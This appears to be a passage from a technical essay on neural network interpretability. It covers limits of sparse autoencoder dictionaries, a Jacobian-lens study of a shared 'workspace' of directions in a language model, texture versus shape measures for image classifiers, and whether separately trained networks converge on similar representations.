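*Feature splitting* is milder. One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a small l. Both are easy to recognise, and someone who wants the general concept can combine them. Splitting becomes a problem if the network itself uses a general category, such as punctuation, but the dictionary only has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks.

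Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when it is cheaper to record only the general concept. They also call this absorption, although here the specific concepts vanish into the general one. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present, and each has the shared fruit direction plus a component of length α of its own. If every active latent costs λ, recording each kind exactly costs λk. Recording only "fruit" costs λ plus an error of kα². The second is cheaper when

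λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two kinds of fruit and 0.28 for ten. On synthetic data, the formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 settings the researchers tried. The designer's choice of penalty can therefore affect whether a dictionary contains "apple" or only "fruit".

### Different dictionaries for the same network

Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start gives a different dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of features reappear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a dictionary can perform well without reproducible features.

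Both dictionaries describe the same network, so their disagreement is not evidence about whether different networks share concepts. The dictionaries may also contain similar information overall, like the two ways of dividing Eisenstat's random walk. Larger dictionaries do not converge on basic units either. Leask and colleagues found that a few simpler "meta-latents" can often approximate a single latent.

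Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle, so that 23:59 is next to 00:01. The position takes two numbers, and neither is enough to identify the time. If an autoencoder covers the circle with 12 evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time, its squared error can reach 6.7% of the signal. With 24 directions, this falls to 1.7%. A larger dictionary keeps splitting the circle into more directions, although the network stores only two numbers. The belief states in the triangle raise the same problem, because they also vary continuously in two dimensions.

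### Random dictionaries and simple probes

Since nobody knows the true directions in a language model, researchers usually judge a dictionary by its usefulness. Korznikov and colleagues tested these judgements by restricting what an autoencoder could learn. In one version, they froze the dictionary at random directions. In another, they let each direction move but required an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

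The restricted versions did almost as well as fully trained ones. On a test of whether a language model could describe what activates a latent, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, at recognising a concept such as sentiment from one latent, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, at editing one fact about a city without changing others. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

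These comparisons are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they first appear. A direction with an overlap of 0.8 with its random start can still have an overlap of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that start, so the second version could still learn a good deal. Frozen directions did worse on some tests, explaining 58% of the variance instead of 85% and scoring about 0.6 on editing, but they matched full training at recognising concepts in some settings. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of autoencoders.

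Comparisons with a *linear probe* are harder to dismiss. A probe is a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling test, no autoencoder latent matched the probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* lists several similar results:

- Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes did better than probes built on autoencoder latents, even with little data or unreliable labels.
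- Wu and colleagues found that autoencoders were worse at steering a model's output than prompting or adding the average difference between two sets of activations.
- A report from DeepMind reached similar conclusions on a task relevant to safety.

Defenders reply that a probe can find only the concepts someone has thought to label. *Position* (2025) recommends using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. This seems reasonable, since a researcher could find a candidate concept in the dictionary and then train a probe for it. But the difficulty with random directions remains, because a readable description is not by itself evidence that the network uses the concept.

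New designs address particular failures. Absorption requires an encoder that responds to "starts with S but not 'short'" and a decoder that adds only "starts with S", so forcing the two to use the same weights can prevent it. Matryoshka autoencoders train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, which encourages the early latents to stay general. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, these autoencoders recovered more of the moderately common directions but missed some of the most common ones. *AbsTopK* (2025) allows a latent to be negative as well as positive, so one direction can cover a pair of opposites. The attribution-guided method uses estimates of how much each latent contributes to the network's output. Of these designs, it is the closest to the earlier sections' approach of judging a summary by its effects elsewhere.

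### A small set of directions that many computations use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used effects on later output to choose the directions themselves. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model. A small change to the activations h at layer ℓ and position t changes the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. The researchers averaged the rates of change over positions and a thousand texts:

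J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

They combined this table with the weights the network uses to turn its final activations into words, which gave one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activations along the "spider" direction make the word "spider" more likely, now or later, on average across many contexts. They call this method the Jacobian lens. Like the cross-covariance method, it depends on how a component relates to something elsewhere, not on how large the component is locally.

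Only about 25 of these directions were active at once in the middle layers, and together they never explained more than 10% of the variance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recording which 25 are active would take about 330 bits, and recording their strengths would take more.

This small part of the activations had a large effect. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. For a fairer test, the researchers represented each unstated concept without the lens, by averaging activations over texts that implied it. They split this average into a lens part, which held 10–15% of the variance, and the rest. Across 90 prompts, swapping only the lens part produced the new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers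 also kept the lens part from changing in response.

So a dictionary could drop the lens part and still explain at least 85% of the variance of such a representation, yet lose most of what determines the answer. The size of the edits doesn't fully explain the difference. In another experiment, the researchers scaled both parts to the same magnitude and tried to change which item the model named from a category. Editing the lens part put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for editing the rest.

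Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its title from a neuroscientific theory in which the brain broadcasts a small shared set of contents to many separate processes. The corresponding test in a language model is whether one edit affects several uses of the same content. The paper reports that exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. In a larger test covering 16 kinds of question, exchanges gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the edits were twice as strong. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model therefore does share content across uses, but far from completely, at least for the directions that this method finds.

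More words were detectable in the same directions when the words were related. While the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were detectable at a time. When the list was all animals, nearly all of them became detectable after the first few items, including animals the model had not reached. The researchers conclude that the activations represented the category rather than the individual entries. This is a sensible way to compress such a list, but it doesn't record which animals were on it.

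Much of what the model does doesn't depend on the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then named the wrong language, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active lens directions at each position brought performance on multi-step reasoning close to zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or most next-word predictions. The lens directions are therefore a shared summary for some later computations, but not a Markov blanket between earlier and later layers.

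Some of the agreement between the directions and the model's words follows from how the researchers defined the directions. The tests on intermediate concepts are better evidence because the model never outputs those concepts. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name. In some layers, later parts of the network amplified certain autoencoder features even more strongly than the lens directions, and the researchers suggest those features may be closer to the true shared directions. An autoencoder may therefore find useful directions even though its loss doesn't rank them by importance. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main measurements come from Anthropic's own models.

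### Texture and shape in image classifiers

In an image, the outline of an animal depends on how distant parts fit together, while its fur is visible in any small patch. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that standard image classifiers relied mainly on texture and people on shape. They used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another, giving, for example, a boat with the texture of a chair. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) states the usual measure:

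shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers).

Shape bias ignores answers that name neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose one classifier names the shape in 200 of 1,000 pictures and the texture in 300, while another names each in only 50. The second has a shape bias of 50% and the first only 40%, although the first recognised four times as many shapes.

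In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found further problems with the original experiment. The supposed textures contained pieces of outline and filled the background as well as the object. Human participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling nine large pieces preserves local shape but not the overall outline, while shuffling 36 small pieces disrupts both.

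| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture smoothed | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

The standard classifier thus depended heavily on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and much less on the overall arrangement. The comparison with texture is less certain because, by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left only 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced accuracy further. This makes the original claim about texture doubtful, but the finding that the classifier depended only weakly on overall shape still holds.

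*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) isolates the long-range information more directly. Both pictures in a pair are made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures, which guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1% of the time.

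Among 86 models, anagram scores ranged from almost nothing to nearly human. Two models had the same architecture and similar accuracy on ordinary photographs (76% and 75%), but scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams. The first had learned from category labels and the second from matching pictures with text. They also differed in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training task, but it does show that accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't determine how much information about overall shape a network represents. Training methods that raise shape bias as usually measured had little or no effect on anagram scores.

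The wolf and the elephant are made of the same pieces, so a summary that scores each piece regardless of its position and adds up the scores must be the same for both. Additive summaries like Wentworth's can therefore lose the large-scale feature unless each term also depends on where its piece is. BagNet, a network that uses only small neighbourhoods, performed close to chance, while DINOv2 scored 61%. When the researchers let each small patch of the image use information only from patches one or two steps away, DINOv2's performance fell sharply in the middle layers. It hardly changed when they blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones.

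### Do separately trained networks agree?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared representation as they become more capable, which they called the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. This is close to Wentworth's convergence claim. Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence for it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *The Platonic Brain* (2026), they argue that making networks deeper or wider can systematically raise similarity scores.

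Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score, can be high even when two networks are unrelated. To compute it, researchers make a table for each network of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare the two tables. If both networks produce unrelated random activations of width d for n inputs, the expected score is about d/(d + n), where 1 would be perfect agreement. With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.09 for a width of 100 and 0.80 for a width of 4,000. Canonical correlations have a similar problem when there are too few samples. Two 30-layer networks also have 900 pairs of layers, so the best pair will score well partly by chance.

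A strong test therefore needs a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with untrained networks with random weights. The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer, and it was strongest on hard problems where the models reasoned badly. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data, not from convergence on a common model of reality.

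The baseline shows that a high score alone can't establish convergence. The paper's conclusion is stronger than the baseline supports, because training could replace an uninformative similarity with a smaller but more meaningful one. The concentration in early layers is more informative, since it suggests that models can represent the input similarly but use that representation differently.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that networks agree on relations between inputs, even across the whole collection, but agree much less as the test requires distances to match more exactly. Similarly, two maps of a country in different projections can agree on how the towns are arranged but disagree on the distances between them.

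Weak agreement on distances doesn't count against the theory of natural latents. The translation theorem requires only that one observer's variable be a function of the other's, and that function can stretch or bend the space in any way. To test the theory more directly, researchers could find a natural latent for separate parts of the input and check whether they can compute it from each network's activations, whatever their geometry.
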